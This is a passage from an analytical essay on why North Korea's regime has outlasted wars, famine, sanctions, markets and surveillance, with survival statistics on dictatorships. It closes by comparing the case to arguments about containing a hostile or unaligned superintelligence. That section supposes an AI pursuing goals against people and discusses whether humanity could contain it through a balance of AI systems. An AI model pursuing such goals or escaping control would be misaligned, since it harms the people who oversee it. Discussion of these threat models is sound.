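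Sanctions were designed for ships, ports and banks, and are a poor defence against hacking and overseas labour. Better security at exchanges and stricter checks on new employees would probably do more. Western governments have still tried to punish the people involved, bypassing the Security Council. In October 2026 eleven countries and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over these activities, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). North Korea's foreign ministry replied that pressure would not work.

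Hacking has not made North Korea independent of China and Russia, though. Many of its programmers need one of the two countries to host them, and Chinese brokers handle much of the laundering. North Korea also needs someone to sell it goods for the stolen money, and China supplies nearly all of its official imports.

### The visit to Beijing

In 2017 China voted for sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear programme. On 1 December 2026 it welcomed Kim Jong-un to Beijing with a 21-gun salute, for the first state visit by a North Korean leader since 1982. Six days earlier Kim had called for a wider role for battlefield nuclear weapons, but neither government's account of the talks mentioned the nuclear issue (Seiler, 2026, *Kim Jong-un’s State Visit*).

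Xi Jinping promised better cross-border infrastructure and easier movement of people and goods. According to Xinhua, he also proposed that the two ruling parties share experience to strengthen their "long-term ruling capacity". Helping the regime last is therefore part of China's stated policy.

It is less clear how much China will deliver. ABC News' *What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the promises had little substance. China accounted for 98% of North Korea's official trade in 2025, but one analyst who had visited the border thought trade had grown only modestly since Xi's trip to Pyongyang in June. Kim most wants the machinery that resolution 2397 forbids. Yun Sun, a China specialist at the Stimson Center, called cooperation that the sanctions restrict "the real test". China's state banks also have reason to be cautious, because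 the United States could cut them off from dollars.

China has practical reasons to prefer Kim's regime to its collapse. If it collapsed, refugees could cross the border, which is about 1,400 kilometres long, and several armies might race to secure around 60 nuclear warheads. Korea might then unite as a US ally, which Mao went to war in 1950 to prevent. The Lowy Institute's *Why Xi’s embrace of Kim raises the price of Korean Peninsula diplomacy* argues that a secure buffer has mattered more to Beijing than foreign disapproval, and that the buffer becomes more valuable as rivalry with Washington grows.

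Kim's weapons do harm China's interests. They give the United States a reason to keep troops and missile defences nearby, and they may eventually persuade South Korea or Japan to build nuclear weapons too. This was enough to make China support sanctions in 2017, but the harm is slow and uncertain, while a North Korean collapse could bring disaster within days.

China therefore has less control over Kim than North Korea's dependence on its trade would suggest. CNA's *What Kim’s state visit reveals about China’s evolving priorities on North Korea* (2026) reports analysts' doubts that closer ties will bring China more leverage. China could do enormous damage by closing the oil pipeline, but Kim knows that it fears the likely result. Milder pressure might only push him back towards Russia. China could threaten him more freely if it could count on a successor friendly to Beijing and able to hold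 the country together, but the Kims have spent decades removing anyone who might qualify.

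## Markets, foreign media and surveillance

Foreign governments could press Kim only as hard as China would tolerate, so many outsiders hoped for slower changes inside North Korea. For about two decades after the famine, people there earned more of their own money and saw more foreign films and news. Since 2020 the state has reversed much of this.

### Why trade and information might weaken the state

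Families that live by trading have less reason to fear losing a state job or ration. Foreign media can undercut the official account of the outside world, especially of South Korea. People who know that others share their doubts find it easier to act together.

Acting together is the hardest part, because people hide their doubts from one another, as they did during the famine. *Political Attitudes under Repression* (Haggard and Noland, 2010) draws on the economist Timur Kuran's explanation of why revolutions such as those of 1989 surprise almost everyone. Once a few people show their anger, others who had kept quiet may join them, and a regime that looked unshakable can fall quickly. Haggard and Noland thought markets might help because people could talk there, away from the closely watched workplace.

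Early in Kim Jong Un's rule, the American think tank Brookings suggested that North Koreans' reliance on markets could lead to economic freedom and eventually to political reform, and that new technology was eroding the country's isolation. It also asked whether this was wishful thinking.

### What people who left have reported

Most of the evidence comes from people who left the country. Haggard and Noland surveyed 300 of them in South Korea in November 2008. Nearly half said all their household's income came from private business when they left, and 69% said at least half did. Among those who had left since 2006, a majority had watched or listened to foreign media, and nobody with access had chosen not to. Those who had used foreign media thought worse of the regime, though people who already disliked it may have been keener to watch or listen.

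The refugees reported much less sign of people acting together. Fewer than 45% said people in the North joked about the government, and fewer than 40% said people complained about it. Even among those who had left most recently, only 8% said people spoke freely about Kim Jong Il, and about as many said people were organising against the government. Between 28% and 29% thought market traders were starting to organise to protect their interests, a share no higher among recent leavers than among those who fled during the famine.

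Private income and foreign media both spread without producing much collective action. One reason may be that people watched foreign films in secret, so they learned about South Korea without finding out what their neighbours thought. Trading also made people dependent on officials in a new way, since 93% of those who had left most recently said that traders had to pay bribes. According to Newswise, Haggard and Noland also found that people who took part in markets were 50% more likely to be arrested.

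A much larger survey by South Korea's Unification Ministry supports the same conclusion. The ministry interviewed 6,351 defectors between 2013 and 2022, according to Michael Lee's *Recent defectors hold Kim Jong-un in lower regard, report shows* (2024). Only 8.4% of those who left before 2000 had used foreign media in the North, compared with 83.3% of those who left between 2016 and 2020. In the later group, 56.3% said they had disapproved of Kim Jong Un's succession while still living there.

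These figures do not represent the whole country. About 82% of the ministry's respondents came from the four provinces along the Chinese border, where smuggled films are easiest to get. About 82% were women, and married women are exempt from state jobs, so the survey probably also overstates how many North Koreans make a living from trade.

Haggard and Noland tried to correct for this kind of bias by using national statistics to estimate how the whole population would have answered. The estimated ratings of the regime were slightly better than the refugees' own, but still below 30 out of 100, and the difference was not statistically significant. This offers only limited reassurance, because the method adjusts for things like region and occupation but not for whatever makes one person risk an escape while a similar neighbour stays. Some of the inputs were also guesses. For example, nobody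 knows what share of North Koreans have ever been in prison, so Haggard and Noland used the lifetime odds of imprisonment for African Americans.

The changes over time are more reliable than the levels, provided the kind of person who leaves the country did not change too much. Bias alone would not easily explain a rise in foreign media use from 8% to 83%.

### The currency reform of 2009

On 30 November 2009, the government suddenly replaced the currency, exchanging 100 old won for one new won. People had one week to change their money, and each household could change only 100,000 old won, according to WSWS (2010), a socialist news site. The 1,000 new won a household could get for this were worth about $33 at the black-market rate of early December, and less than $2 by the end of January.

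Haggard and Noland (2010) report in *The Winter of Their Discontent* that a central bank official openly said the reform was meant to curb private trade. Lankov describes how the state had already been trying for some years to regain the control over society that it lost between 1994 and 2002. The authorities also closed markets, and food became scarcer and more expensive.

The public reaction was unusual for North Korea. *Markets reshape daily life in North Korea but an uprising remains unlikely* (Seibo, 2026) mentions confrontations with officials and reports of people burning their useless banknotes. Outsiders could not confirm most of these stories, but the government's response suggests the anger was real. On 5 February 2010 the premier, Kim Yong Il, reportedly told a gathering of neighbourhood leaders, "I offer a sincere apology about the currency reform". Foster-Carter (2010), in *North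 Korea*, reports that the party then ordered local authorities to reopen the markets and stop regulating food sales, at least until state distribution was working again. His source for the order was Good Friends, a South Korean Buddhist aid group with contacts in the North.

In March, South Korea's Yonhap news agency reported that a firing squad had executed Pak Nam Gi, the party's finance chief. The Korea Times' *NK Official Executed Over Currency Reform* (2010) cites an anonymous source who said that Pak had taken all the blame and that the reform's failure had hurt Kim Jong Il's plan to hand power to his son. South Korea's intelligence service could not confirm the execution. CBS News' *N. Korea Executes Former Official* repeats Yonhap's claim that many North Koreans saw Pak as a scapegoat. He probably was one, since nobody would have attempted such a reform without Kim Jong Il's approval.

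This reform caused more open anger than the famine had. The famine spread slowly and left people exhausted. The reform took money from nearly everyone with savings in the same week, so people knew their neighbours were angry too, even without foreign radio or secret networks. The victims also included people with some money and connections, and the leadership was preparing a succession at the time.

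The public made the state abandon an important policy in about ten weeks. This was not a check, since the government did not give the savings back, the camps stayed open, and nobody is known to have won any political right. According to the study that Seibo summarises, the leadership now has to take economic grievances into account, although the opposition remains fragmented and leaderless.

Foster-Carter thought history might remember the episode as pivotal. He wrote that the state might survive, as China and Vietnam had, if its leaders accepted the market, but that there was "no hope" if they kept fighting it. Kim Jong Un accepted the markets for several years and then began to take back control of them. His government has survived both policies.

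### How the state regained control of trade

Kim Jong Un's government avoided another sudden attack on people's savings. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens explains in Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives* that the government formalised some kinds of trade, then regulated and taxed them. Money that had gone to traders and corrupt local officials went to the central government instead. This suggests a weakness in the theory that markets loosen the state's hold, since a market that needs official permits can also give the state revenue and control.

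The government tightened its controls much further after the border closed in January 2020. According to OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), it began labelling private commerce "anti-socialist". Markets stayed open, but for fewer hours and with fewer goods, and permission to trade became harder to get. The state also took over most sales of grain and, after a 2022 law, medicine.

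Most people now have to buy their grain from state shops, so the government has regained much of its power over food without bringing back general rations. *Strategies of Political Control under Kim Jong Un* (2023) uses the term "coercive distribution" for the state's renewed role as a supplier, which makes people depend on the government.

Escapees told OHCHR that some people died of hunger between 2021 and 2023, yet no public anger like that of 2009 is known to have followed. The government may have hidden any such anger better. But it also introduced the new controls gradually, during an epidemic that gave it an excuse, and people did not all suffer the same loss on the same day.

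### The closed border

Goods for the markets and most of the foreign films had come across the border with China, which was also the main way out of the country. The government started to reinforce the border in 2014, and during the pandemic guards had orders to shoot people on sight. *Digital Architecture of Control* (Baek 2024) cites a Human Rights Watch count of 38 guard posts before the pandemic and at least 6,056 since.

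The number of North Korean defectors reaching South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 229 in 2020 and 63 in 2021, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Number of North Korean Defectors Going to South Korea Remains Low*. Strict pandemic rules and facial recognition in Chinese cities contributed to the fall by making it harder for North Koreans to travel through China unnoticed. The number had recovered only to 236 by 2024, and Asia Business Daily's *236 North Korean Defectors Entered Korea Last Year* attributes that year's increase to people who had already lived in China or other countries for a long time. Because so few people who left North Korea recently have reached the South, outsiders know least about the years of tightest state control.

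### The laws against foreign culture

North Korea had long banned foreign films and music, but people who got caught could often bribe their way out of punishment. Three laws later made the bans more detailed and the penalties harsher.

| Year | Law | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Rejecting Reactionary Thought and Culture | Punishes people who watch, keep or distribute media from "hostile" countries |
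| 2021 | Youth Education Guarantee | Extends the controls on foreign culture among young people |
| 2023 | Protecting the Pyongyang Cultural Language | Bans ways of speaking that do not fit official culture, such as South Korean slang |

The 2020 and 2023 laws allow the death penalty. James Heenan, the UN human rights office's representative in Seoul, said in remarks published by UN Geneva that the state had executed people for distributing foreign media above a certain level, and not just for watching it. The distinction matters because distributors connect viewers with one another. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; North Korea 2025* reports that punishment for distribution continued that year.

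The state also lets shops sell approved films as substitutes, mostly old ones from China, India, Vietnam and the Soviet Union. One person told Baek in March 2023 that it made little sense to endanger a whole household for a more interesting film when these were legal. Baek found that people had become more cautious. Many used to buy files a decade earlier but now share them quietly with friends they trust. She has worked on projects to send information into North Korea, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the state is blocking it, though she may have a reason to stress the problem's urgency.

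### The UN's assessment of the decade

The OHCHR report covers January 2014 to May 2025 and draws on interviews with 314 victims and witnesses who left North Korea during that time. It concludes that human rights there did not improve overall and in many respects got worse, and says that "no other population is under such restrictions in today's world."

At least six new laws widened the use of the death penalty. Forced labour increased, especially in "shock brigades", teams the state sends to mines and building sites. The government also put thousands of orphans and street children to work in coal mines and other dangerous places. At least four political prison camps were still operating. More than 40% of the population was undernourished. The government had not carried out most of the 19 recommendations the UN commission of inquiry made to it in 2014.

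The witnesses also described some improvements. Judges increasingly addressed detainees by name instead of number, and the state punished relatives for a person's crimes less strictly than before. Former detainees said the authorities had installed cameras in detention facilities and created a way to report guards, though many were too frightened to complain. These details make the rest of the testimony more believable, because witnesses who only wanted to condemn the government would probably have left them out.

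North Korea has admitted no international UN staff since 2020, so the office could not check these accounts on the ground. It used satellite images to study the camps, and that evidence does not depend on what escapees remember. Its findings on new laws are also fairly secure because outsiders have obtained some of the texts. It is harder to tell how often the state applies the harshest penalties.

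OHCHR warns that less corruption would make it harder for North Koreans to travel, find work or escape harsh treatment, since bribing an official is often the only way to do so. But bribery is most dangerous for people too poor to pay. Almost all the former senior officials OHCHR interviewed said they could not avoid taking bribes, because their salaries were too low and their organisations expected them to raise money.

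### Phones, networks and cameras

In the late 2000s, officers from a task force known as Group 109 or Bureau 109 searched for foreign films by cutting off the electricity to an apartment building in the evening, which trapped discs inside the players. They then went from door to door to see what people had been watching. People adapted, and the state began to build its controls into the devices.

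About seven million North Koreans own smartphones, Baek writes. The phones run on Android but can't access the internet. Their software blocks files that lack a North Korean digital signature, and sometimes deletes them. An application called Trace Viewer can take screenshots, which the police can inspect later. According to Baek, it can also switch on the microphone without the user's knowledge. People still buy and carry the phones willingly because they are useful for trade and for talking to relatives.

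The authorities planned the mobile network with surveillance in mind. Notes of meetings between the state telephone company and its Egyptian partner, Orascom, show that eavesdropping was among the government's main concerns before the service opened in December 2008. Near the Chinese border, where people use smuggled phones to call abroad, the state has installed newer detectors that pick up the phones' signals.

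Williams and Slavney (2024), in *Digital Surveillance in North Korea*, used state media, technical journals and 40 interviews with escapees to study other systems. They also conducted a rare survey inside North Korea, of 100 people living in ten provinces. The respondents were recruited through personal contacts, so they may not be typical. Almost all said the state had taken their fingerprints.

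Williams and Slavney found cameras in most of the classrooms that state media showed in its coverage of major cities. A head teacher can use them to zoom in on a single pupil or teacher. Cameras began appearing at road junctions in Pyongyang around 2016 and on the roads in and out of the city after 2021. Payment apps, mostly run by state banks, also give the government a record of what people buy.

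Power cuts limit electronic surveillance. Some escapees from the countryside spoke of months without electricity, and even in Pyongyang there is often power for only a few hours a day. The state therefore still relies mainly on people to watch each other. By some estimates, one North Korean in 20 is part of the surveillance system, and an informer can notice things that a camera would probably miss, such as a neighbour who starts turning off the lights at a different time.

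### How much of this is artificial intelligence

Some of these systems use AI, but many do not. A phone can check a file's digital signature with ordinary software, and a head teacher can watch a classroom camera without AI.

| Technology | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | North Korean organisations have developed it, and state media have reported its use at Pyongyang's airport | Police follow individuals across a city |
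| Number-plate recognition | North Korean journals discuss how to do it, and cameras watch major roads | Cameras across the country track every car automatically |
| Fingerprints and photographs | The state collects them for new identity cards | Police can search them instantly and link them to cameras, phones and payments |

Williams and Slavney write that the state may not yet be able to use all the data it can collect. Williams told reporters that the biggest obstacle was probably computing infrastructure, according to The Star's *North Korea is buying Chinese surveillance cameras* (2024). Daily NK, a news site with sources in the North, describes what the state could do with a Chinese AI surveillance system, but only as a possibility. Baek's forecast that China will let its companies sell such technology to North Korea is reasonable but uncertain. Williams and Slavney finished their research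 in 2023, so they may understate what the state can do now.

### Whether technology has helped the state or its citizens

Cheap technology seems to have helped citizens more than the state until about 2020. Discs, USB sticks and small Chinese media players let people watch foreign films at home, and the state struggled to detect it. The Unification Ministry's 83% figure comes from people who left in the last years of that period, when North Korean phones already had many of their controls.

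Since then the state has had the advantage, but digital technology is probably only part of the reason. Much of the advantage came from fences, armed guards and executions, all of which a government could have used a century ago. The closed border also made the phone controls more effective, because smugglers brought in fewer foreign files and unmodified devices.

Some citizens still evade the state's controls on their devices. Baek describes students who unlock their phones to play forbidden files, and technicians who wipe government employees' devices for a fee. In late 2021, police arrested a student at the Pyongyang University of Science and Technology for hacking other people's accounts. These skills help individuals avoid punishment, and a few could help people communicate safely, but there is no sign yet that anyone has used them to organise.

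The greater long-term danger for citizens may be that surveillance makes officials harder to bribe. Williams and Slavney found that some of the new systems also watch the security services, apparently for this purpose. A policeman who once took money to overlook a USB stick may now be on camera.

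## What the cases share and what one surviving state can show

North Korea has survived seven occasions or pressures that might have checked it. None ended the regime or stopped its gravest abuses, but some came much closer than others.

| Occasion | Who could have acted | What they needed | What stopped them | What changed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, 1950 | The United States, South Korea and their allies | To take the whole country while China stayed out | Chinese troops | Bombing destroyed much of the North, and deterrence followed |
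| Party challenge, 1956 | Kim's critics, with Soviet and Chinese support | A majority on the Central Committee, or years of foreign pressure | Kim's control of appointments, then the allies' change of priorities | Kim took his critics back for some months |
| Famine, 1990s | Townspeople and soldiers | Protests in several cities at once, and soldiers who refused to shoot | A lack of independent organisations, informers, and punishment of families | Markets fed much of the population |
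| Successions, 1994 and 2011 | Generals and senior officials | A split whose winners wanted milder rule | Prepared heirs, divided security forces and purges | Many top officials lost their posts |
| Nuclear crises, from 1994 | The United States | A war it could accept, or a bargain both sides kept | The danger to Seoul, mutual distrust and later the bomb | Plutonium production stopped for eight years |
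| Sanctions, from 2006 | China above all | Willingness to risk a collapse | Fear of that collapse, and later Russia's need for shells | Official exports fell by more than 90% |
| Markets and foreign media, from the late 1990s | Traders and viewers | A safe way to act together | A closed border, executions and controls on devices | The state retreated from its 2009 currency reform |

The regime came closest to ending in October 1950. The 1956 challenge worked briefly, and the famine changed how most people got their food for a generation. The nuclear bargains and the sanctions were mainly attempts at containment.

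### Three possible common causes

A patron stepped in to help the regime in only some of the cases. This clearly happened in 1950, and Chinese and Russian help did much to weaken the sanctions. But in 1956 China and the Soviet Union supported Kim's critics, and he recovered when the two countries stopped pressing him. By the time of the famine, the Soviet Union no longer existed and China was sending less oil.

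Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, consider foreign support a secondary influence on how long revolutionary regimes last. They note that the four regimes that gained most from Soviet aid (Angola, Cuba, Mozambique and Vietnam) all outlived the Soviet Union by more than three decades. That is a good reason not to attribute survival entirely to foreign patrons, but China's help was not secondary in 1950, when North Korea had almost no army left.

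Another possible common factor is that insiders could not coordinate. This fits the famine, the successions and the spread of markets, and it partly fits 1956, when the critics made a plan but could not keep it secret. Song and Wright (2018), in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, trace the problem back to the founding of the state. People who fight their way to power together usually form an army or party that can later bargain with its leader. North Korea's factions never had to fight for power together, because the Soviet army took the country from Japan.

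The Soviet occupiers also disarmed perhaps 2,000 Korean soldiers who arrived from China, and let Kim organise the new security forces. In December 1950 Kim dismissed Mu Chong, the leading general among the Yan'an veterans, shortly before northern and Chinese officers began to run the war together. So the critics of 1956 lacked soldiers partly because of decisions that Kim and his first patron, the Soviet Union, had made years earlier. The two causes are hard to separate because a patron helped create the coordination problem.

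The remaining explanation is that outsiders who could have acted judged the likely consequences too severe. It fits the American decision not to bomb Yongbyon in 1994 and China's reluctance to enforce sanctions fully. It also fits the famine, when the United States and South Korea tried to prevent a sudden collapse. It does not fit October 1950, when the Americans were willing to fight for the whole country. This explanation is also the easiest to misuse, because one can claim that any government that did nothing must have feared the consequences. It is convincing for 1994 because the planners left casualty estimates.

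No single cause fits all seven cases, though each case fits at least one. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the cases include only checks that failed. A better test is whether the causes were missing where regimes fell. In East Germany in 1989, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks and protesters had churches to meet in. In 2003, Saddam Hussein's Iraq had no patron willing to defend it, and the American government thought the consequences of war would be acceptable. The Khmer Rouge fit less well. They had China as a patron, but Vietnam overthrew them within weeks, before China attacked Vietnam in response. A patron apparently has to be willing to fight and able to act before the regime falls.

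The seven cases are also not independent tests, because each outcome changed the conditions for the next. The purges after 1956 removed people who might have contested the succession, and the standoff that followed the war put Seoul at risk in 1994. Levitsky and Way describe a similar general pattern, in which radical new governments provoke wars at home or abroad. These wars destroy some of the governments, and the survivors come out with a united elite, loyal security forces and few rival organisations. Four of the 20 revolutionary regimes they study fell early to military defeat, all in small states exposed to foreign armies. North Korea nearly met the same end, and its rescue left it much harder to overthrow, so a failed attempt to check a regime can be worse than no attempt.

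### Why "eventually" needs a date

North Korea is what statisticians call a censored observation, a case whose end nobody has seen yet, so only its minimum duration is known. A patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends is another example. The regime's full lifetime is at least 78 years and could turn out to be 79 or 300. Leaving such cases out of an average, or counting 78 years as North Korea's full lifetime, makes regimes look shorter-lived than they are.

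One surviving state cannot refute the claim that uncontrolled states are eventually checked, but it can refute a version with a deadline. North Korea has already disproved the claim that all such regimes fall within 75 years, and if it survives past 2048 it will disprove the claim that they all fall within a century. Anyone who wants to base a decision on the claim has to give it a deadline.

A simple model makes it possible to say how surprising 78 years is. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance that a regime still standing falls within the next year, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of surviving for t years is then

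S(t) = exp(−ht).

With a hypothetical annual hazard rate of 2%, the chance of lasting 78 years is exp(−1.56), or 21%. With a hypothetical rate of 4%, it is exp(−3.12), or 4.4%.

People discuss North Korea because it survived, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one regime of its kind would survive, rather than the 4.4% chance for North Korea alone. Suppose that 12 such regimes began at the same time and that their fates were independent. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, each has a 21% chance of lasting 78 years. The chance that all 12 fall in that time is (1 − 0.21)¹², or about 6%, so the chance of at least one survivor is 94%. At 4% a year, it is 42%. We should therefore expect at least one survivor at the lower rate, and one would be no great surprise at the higher rate.

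Real regimes do not fall independently of one another. Dimitrov, in *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* (2013), counts 15 communist regimes before the collapse, of which 10 fell between 1989 and 1991 and five survived. When one shock can bring down many regimes together, all of them are more likely to fall, so 94% and 42% are probably too high for the assumed rates.

Under the formula, every regime eventually falls if the hazard rate is constant and above zero, but this can take centuries. At a rate of 0.1% a year, half of all regimes would still be standing after almost 700 years.

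A constant hazard rate also doesn't make an old regime overdue to fall. North Korea's chance of falling in the next 20 years would be 33% at a rate of 2% a year, or 55% at 4%, the same as for a new regime.

### What if some regimes never fall?

The pessimistic possibility is that a few regimes are permanent. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 5% of regimes never fall and the rest have a hazard rate of 2%. After 78 years, 1,000 regimes would be reduced to the 50 permanent ones and about 200 of the other 950. A regime that had lasted that long would have a 20% chance of being permanent. If the ordinary regimes had a hazard rate of 4%, only about 42 of them would remain, and a surviving regime would have a 54% chance of being permanent.

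The answer depends heavily on the 5%, which is invented.

| Assumed share of regimes that never fall | Chance that a 78-year-old regime is permanent, if the others' hazard rate is 2% | The same, if it is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5% | 19% |
| 5% | 20% | 54% |
| 20% | 54% | 85% |

North Korea's survival is evidence that its regime is permanent, since it multiplies the odds by about five in the middle column and 23 in the last. But it doesn't determine the starting share. Someone who starts out thinking permanent regimes are impossible will still think so after 78 years, or after any longer period.

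Waiting longer would not soon show whether North Korea's regime is permanent. A regime with an annual hazard rate of 0.1% has a 92% chance of lasting 78 years, and a permanent one has a 100% chance, so surviving that long barely distinguishes them. The next 20 years would not help much either. If 5% of regimes are permanent, North Korea's chance of falling by 2046 is about 26% when the ordinary hazard rate is 2%, and about 25% when it is 4%. The higher rate makes an ordinary regime more likely to fall but also makes it less likely that a regime this old is ordinary, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

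A better estimate would need data on many regimes, including those that fell, and some knowledge of why they fell. Even a large sample could only show that permanent regimes are rare, since nobody can watch a regime forever.

### How long real dictatorships last

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 dictatorships that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. In its data, a regime ends when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when a different group replaces the rulers by force, or when the rulers themselves change the basic rules about who can lead. The Kims' two successions do not count as endings, because each time a son succeeded his father under the same rules.

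How durable dictatorships appear depends heavily on what counts as a breakdown. Counting the fall of individual leaders would make them look about half as durable, because a regime often outlives its leader. Counting only transitions to democracy would make them look about twice as durable, because more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another dictatorship. In Iran, for example, a clerical regime replaced the shah's in 1979. Such cases support the claim that regimes eventually fall, but they may bring little relief to the people living in those countries.

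Levitsky and Way used the same data, extended back to 1900, to study regimes that came out of violent social revolutions. They found that 71% of revolutionary regimes survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other regimes. In an earlier article from the same project, *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) attributed this to the military threats such regimes face early on. According to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020), they found that revolutionary regimes were 74% less likely than others to fall in any given year, after adjusting for wealth, growth, population and oil and gas production.

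The 71% figure comes from the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to handle censored cases. For each fall, in order of the regime's age, the method calculates the share of regimes still under observation that survived, then multiplies these shares together. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* lists 20 revolutionary regimes, but two of them, in Finland and Hungary, lasted only months. Of the other 18, four fell within 12 years and 14 survived. Rwanda's and Eritrea's regimes were only 21 and 22 years old when the data ended in 2015, so they drop out at those ages without counting as falls. Guinea-Bissau's regime fell at 25, when 12 were still under observation. Multiplying 14/18 by 11/12 gives 71%.

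Putting Finland and Hungary back in lowers the figure to 64%. With so few regimes, the figure depends a good deal on which ones are included.

The table below converts these findings into constant hazard rates. The rates for monarchies and military regimes are from Geddes and colleagues, and the rate for all dictatorships follows from their average duration of about 14 years. The other two rates follow from the shares that survived for 30 years.

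| Group | Chance of falling each year | Chance of lasting 78 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Military regimes | 13% | 0.004% |
| All dictatorships since 1946 | 7% | 0.4% |
| Non-revolutionary regimes since 1900 | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Monarchies | 2% | 21% |
| Revolutionary regimes since 1900 | 1.1% | 41% |

The last column is rough, because real hazard rates change with age and few regimes have existed for long enough to test it.

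It isn't obvious which row North Korea belongs in, and the choice affects the result more than any refinement of the formula would. Power has passed from father to son twice, as in a monarchy. Levitsky and Way's list of 20 revolutionary regimes leaves North Korea out, presumably because they require a movement from below to overthrow the old state, and in Korea a foreign army did that. But Song and Wright note that an earlier list by Levitsky and Way, with 25 regimes, included it. North Korea also has the features that Levitsky and Way think make revolutionary regimes last. Its survival so far is unremarkable for a revolutionary regime, but for a non-revolutionary one the odds against it were about 75 to 1.

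Song and Wright found four dictatorships that lasted more than 70 years, in Mexico, Mongolia, the Soviet Union and South Africa, and all four have ended. In 2018 North Korea's was the oldest surviving dictatorship that was not a monarchy, with China's close behind. North Korea's has not yet lasted as long as Mexico's, which ruled for 85 years. These examples give some support to the claim that uncontrolled states are eventually checked, but four cases cannot show that North Korea's regime must end too.

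### Durable, but perhaps not stable

A regime can last a long time because it can survive almost anything, or because the thing that would destroy it has not happened yet. In *Durability vs. Stability*, a post written when the Kims had ruled for 64 years, Bryan Caplan calls a regime durable if it has lasted, and stable if it could survive many different kinds of disturbance. The Kims were clearly durable, and had survived a few great shocks, including a war and the loss of Soviet energy subsidies. But they kept such tight control that nobody, perhaps including themselves, knew whether they could survive reform.

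In the "stationary bandit" theory, a ruler who expects to stay in power wants the economy to grow, because he will have more to take. Yet North Korea's rulers have stayed in power for generations and kept their country poor. Caplan's explanation is that they know one way to keep power and cannot tell whether another would work. Even a 10% chance that reform would bring down the regime could deter a ruler.

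North Korea's account of the Soviet collapse supports him. *Saving Socialism* (2026), a study of North Korean newspapers, speeches and textbooks, finds that the leadership blamed the collapse on weakened ideology and Western influence. The leadership concluded that it needed tighter indoctrination, a leading role for the army and its own nuclear weapons. In 1992 Kim Jong Il told senior officials that parties in other countries had accepted reform because bigger countries did. In 1997 the main state newspaper said Eastern Europe had only had "imported socialism".

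Propagandists also presented family succession as a safeguard against collapse, although Kim Il Sung had chosen his son long before 1991. The propagandists' account is self-serving and ignores how often Moscow had forced its allies to obey. But it suggests that the regime has deliberately avoided Soviet-style reforms, so nobody has seen whether it could survive them.

North Korea has not faced several other shocks. It has never lost the support of China and Russia at the same time, and no Kim has died leaving only a child as heir. Its past hazard rate reflects the dangers it has met and may be a poor guide to how the state would fare under these shocks.

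The hazard rate could also rise as the regime ages. Levitsky and Way argue that in revolutionary regimes, surveillance and party control of the army last well, but elite unity weakens as the founders die and the original threat recedes. Later generations of officers may also be less willing to shoot at crowds, as Soviet leaders found in the late 1980s. North Korea's founding generation is gone, but its leaders can still point to a hostile border. They have not had to face a large crowd, so the regime's long survival also doesn't show whether its soldiers would shoot at one.

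### Kennan's prediction

The best-known forecast that a contained dictatorship would change is from the American diplomat George Kennan. In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947), he recommended patient resistance to Soviet expansion, which he expected to encourage "either the break-up or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". He reasoned that a movement convinced that its victory was inevitable could not face frustration indefinitely without adjusting. He also thought the Soviet system had internal weaknesses, including a tired population and an untested way of passing on power.

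Kennan was right about the Soviet Union. Its government mellowed after Stalin died, and the state broke up in 1991. His timing was less impressive. He gave no firm date, but he asked what might happen if the West contained Soviet power for 10 to 15 years. By 1962, the end of that period, the Soviet Union had mellowed at home but was nowhere near breaking up, and it lasted another 29 years.

Even then, according to Anderson, a former Canadian official, most specialists thought the Soviet regime old and corrupt, but few expected it to disappear completely. Gorbachev hoped his reforms would fix the system, but they removed its supports. Kennan had offered mellowing and break-up as alternatives, but in this case an attempt at mellowing led to the break-up.

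North Korea has had neither outcome in 73 years of containment since the armistice. A defender of Kennan can reply that North Korea was never contained in the way he had in mind. North Korea had China to save it, while the Soviet Union had no stronger ally, and Soviet leaders also had to support an empire and compete with the United States.

This is a good defence, but it narrows the prediction to large states that have to survive on their own. North Korea's history also weakens the reasoning about frustration. The state failed to conquer the South, has survived for seven decades since, and this year removed reunification from its constitution. A regime can apparently adjust to frustration by giving up a goal abroad while keeping its methods at home.

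## What the case implies for arguments about AI

Nobody has brought North Korea under control in 78 years, yet most of the world has grown much richer in that time. An optimist about AI can take this as evidence that people could live alongside a hostile AI, while a pessimist can answer that the world was lucky that this hostile agent was weak.

### The optimistic reading

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence", meaning an AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. His example is North Korea, which might have conquered the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but is a poor outcast among today's states. The damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power compared with everyone else's.

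Containing North Korea only required its neighbours to stay stronger and make an invasion too damaging for Kim to attempt. It did not require Kim to mellow, his people to rebel, or China to abandon him. If the same holds for AI, people need most of the world's AI to defend them, or at least not to join an attack, but they do not need to keep every powerful system under control forever. A hostile system could then remain a dangerous nuisance for decades.

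Engineers would also need to achieve less under this argument. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), perfect alignment, in which an AI's goals exactly match people's, is mathematically impossible. The researchers propose a diverse set of AI systems that balance and correct one another.

Such a balance would fail if one system got far ahead of the rest. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, gives reasons to think that none will. He expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns and physical limits on hardware to slow any system that improves itself, which should give rivals time to catch up. Weaker systems could also form a coalition against one that tried to dominate them, as states have often done.

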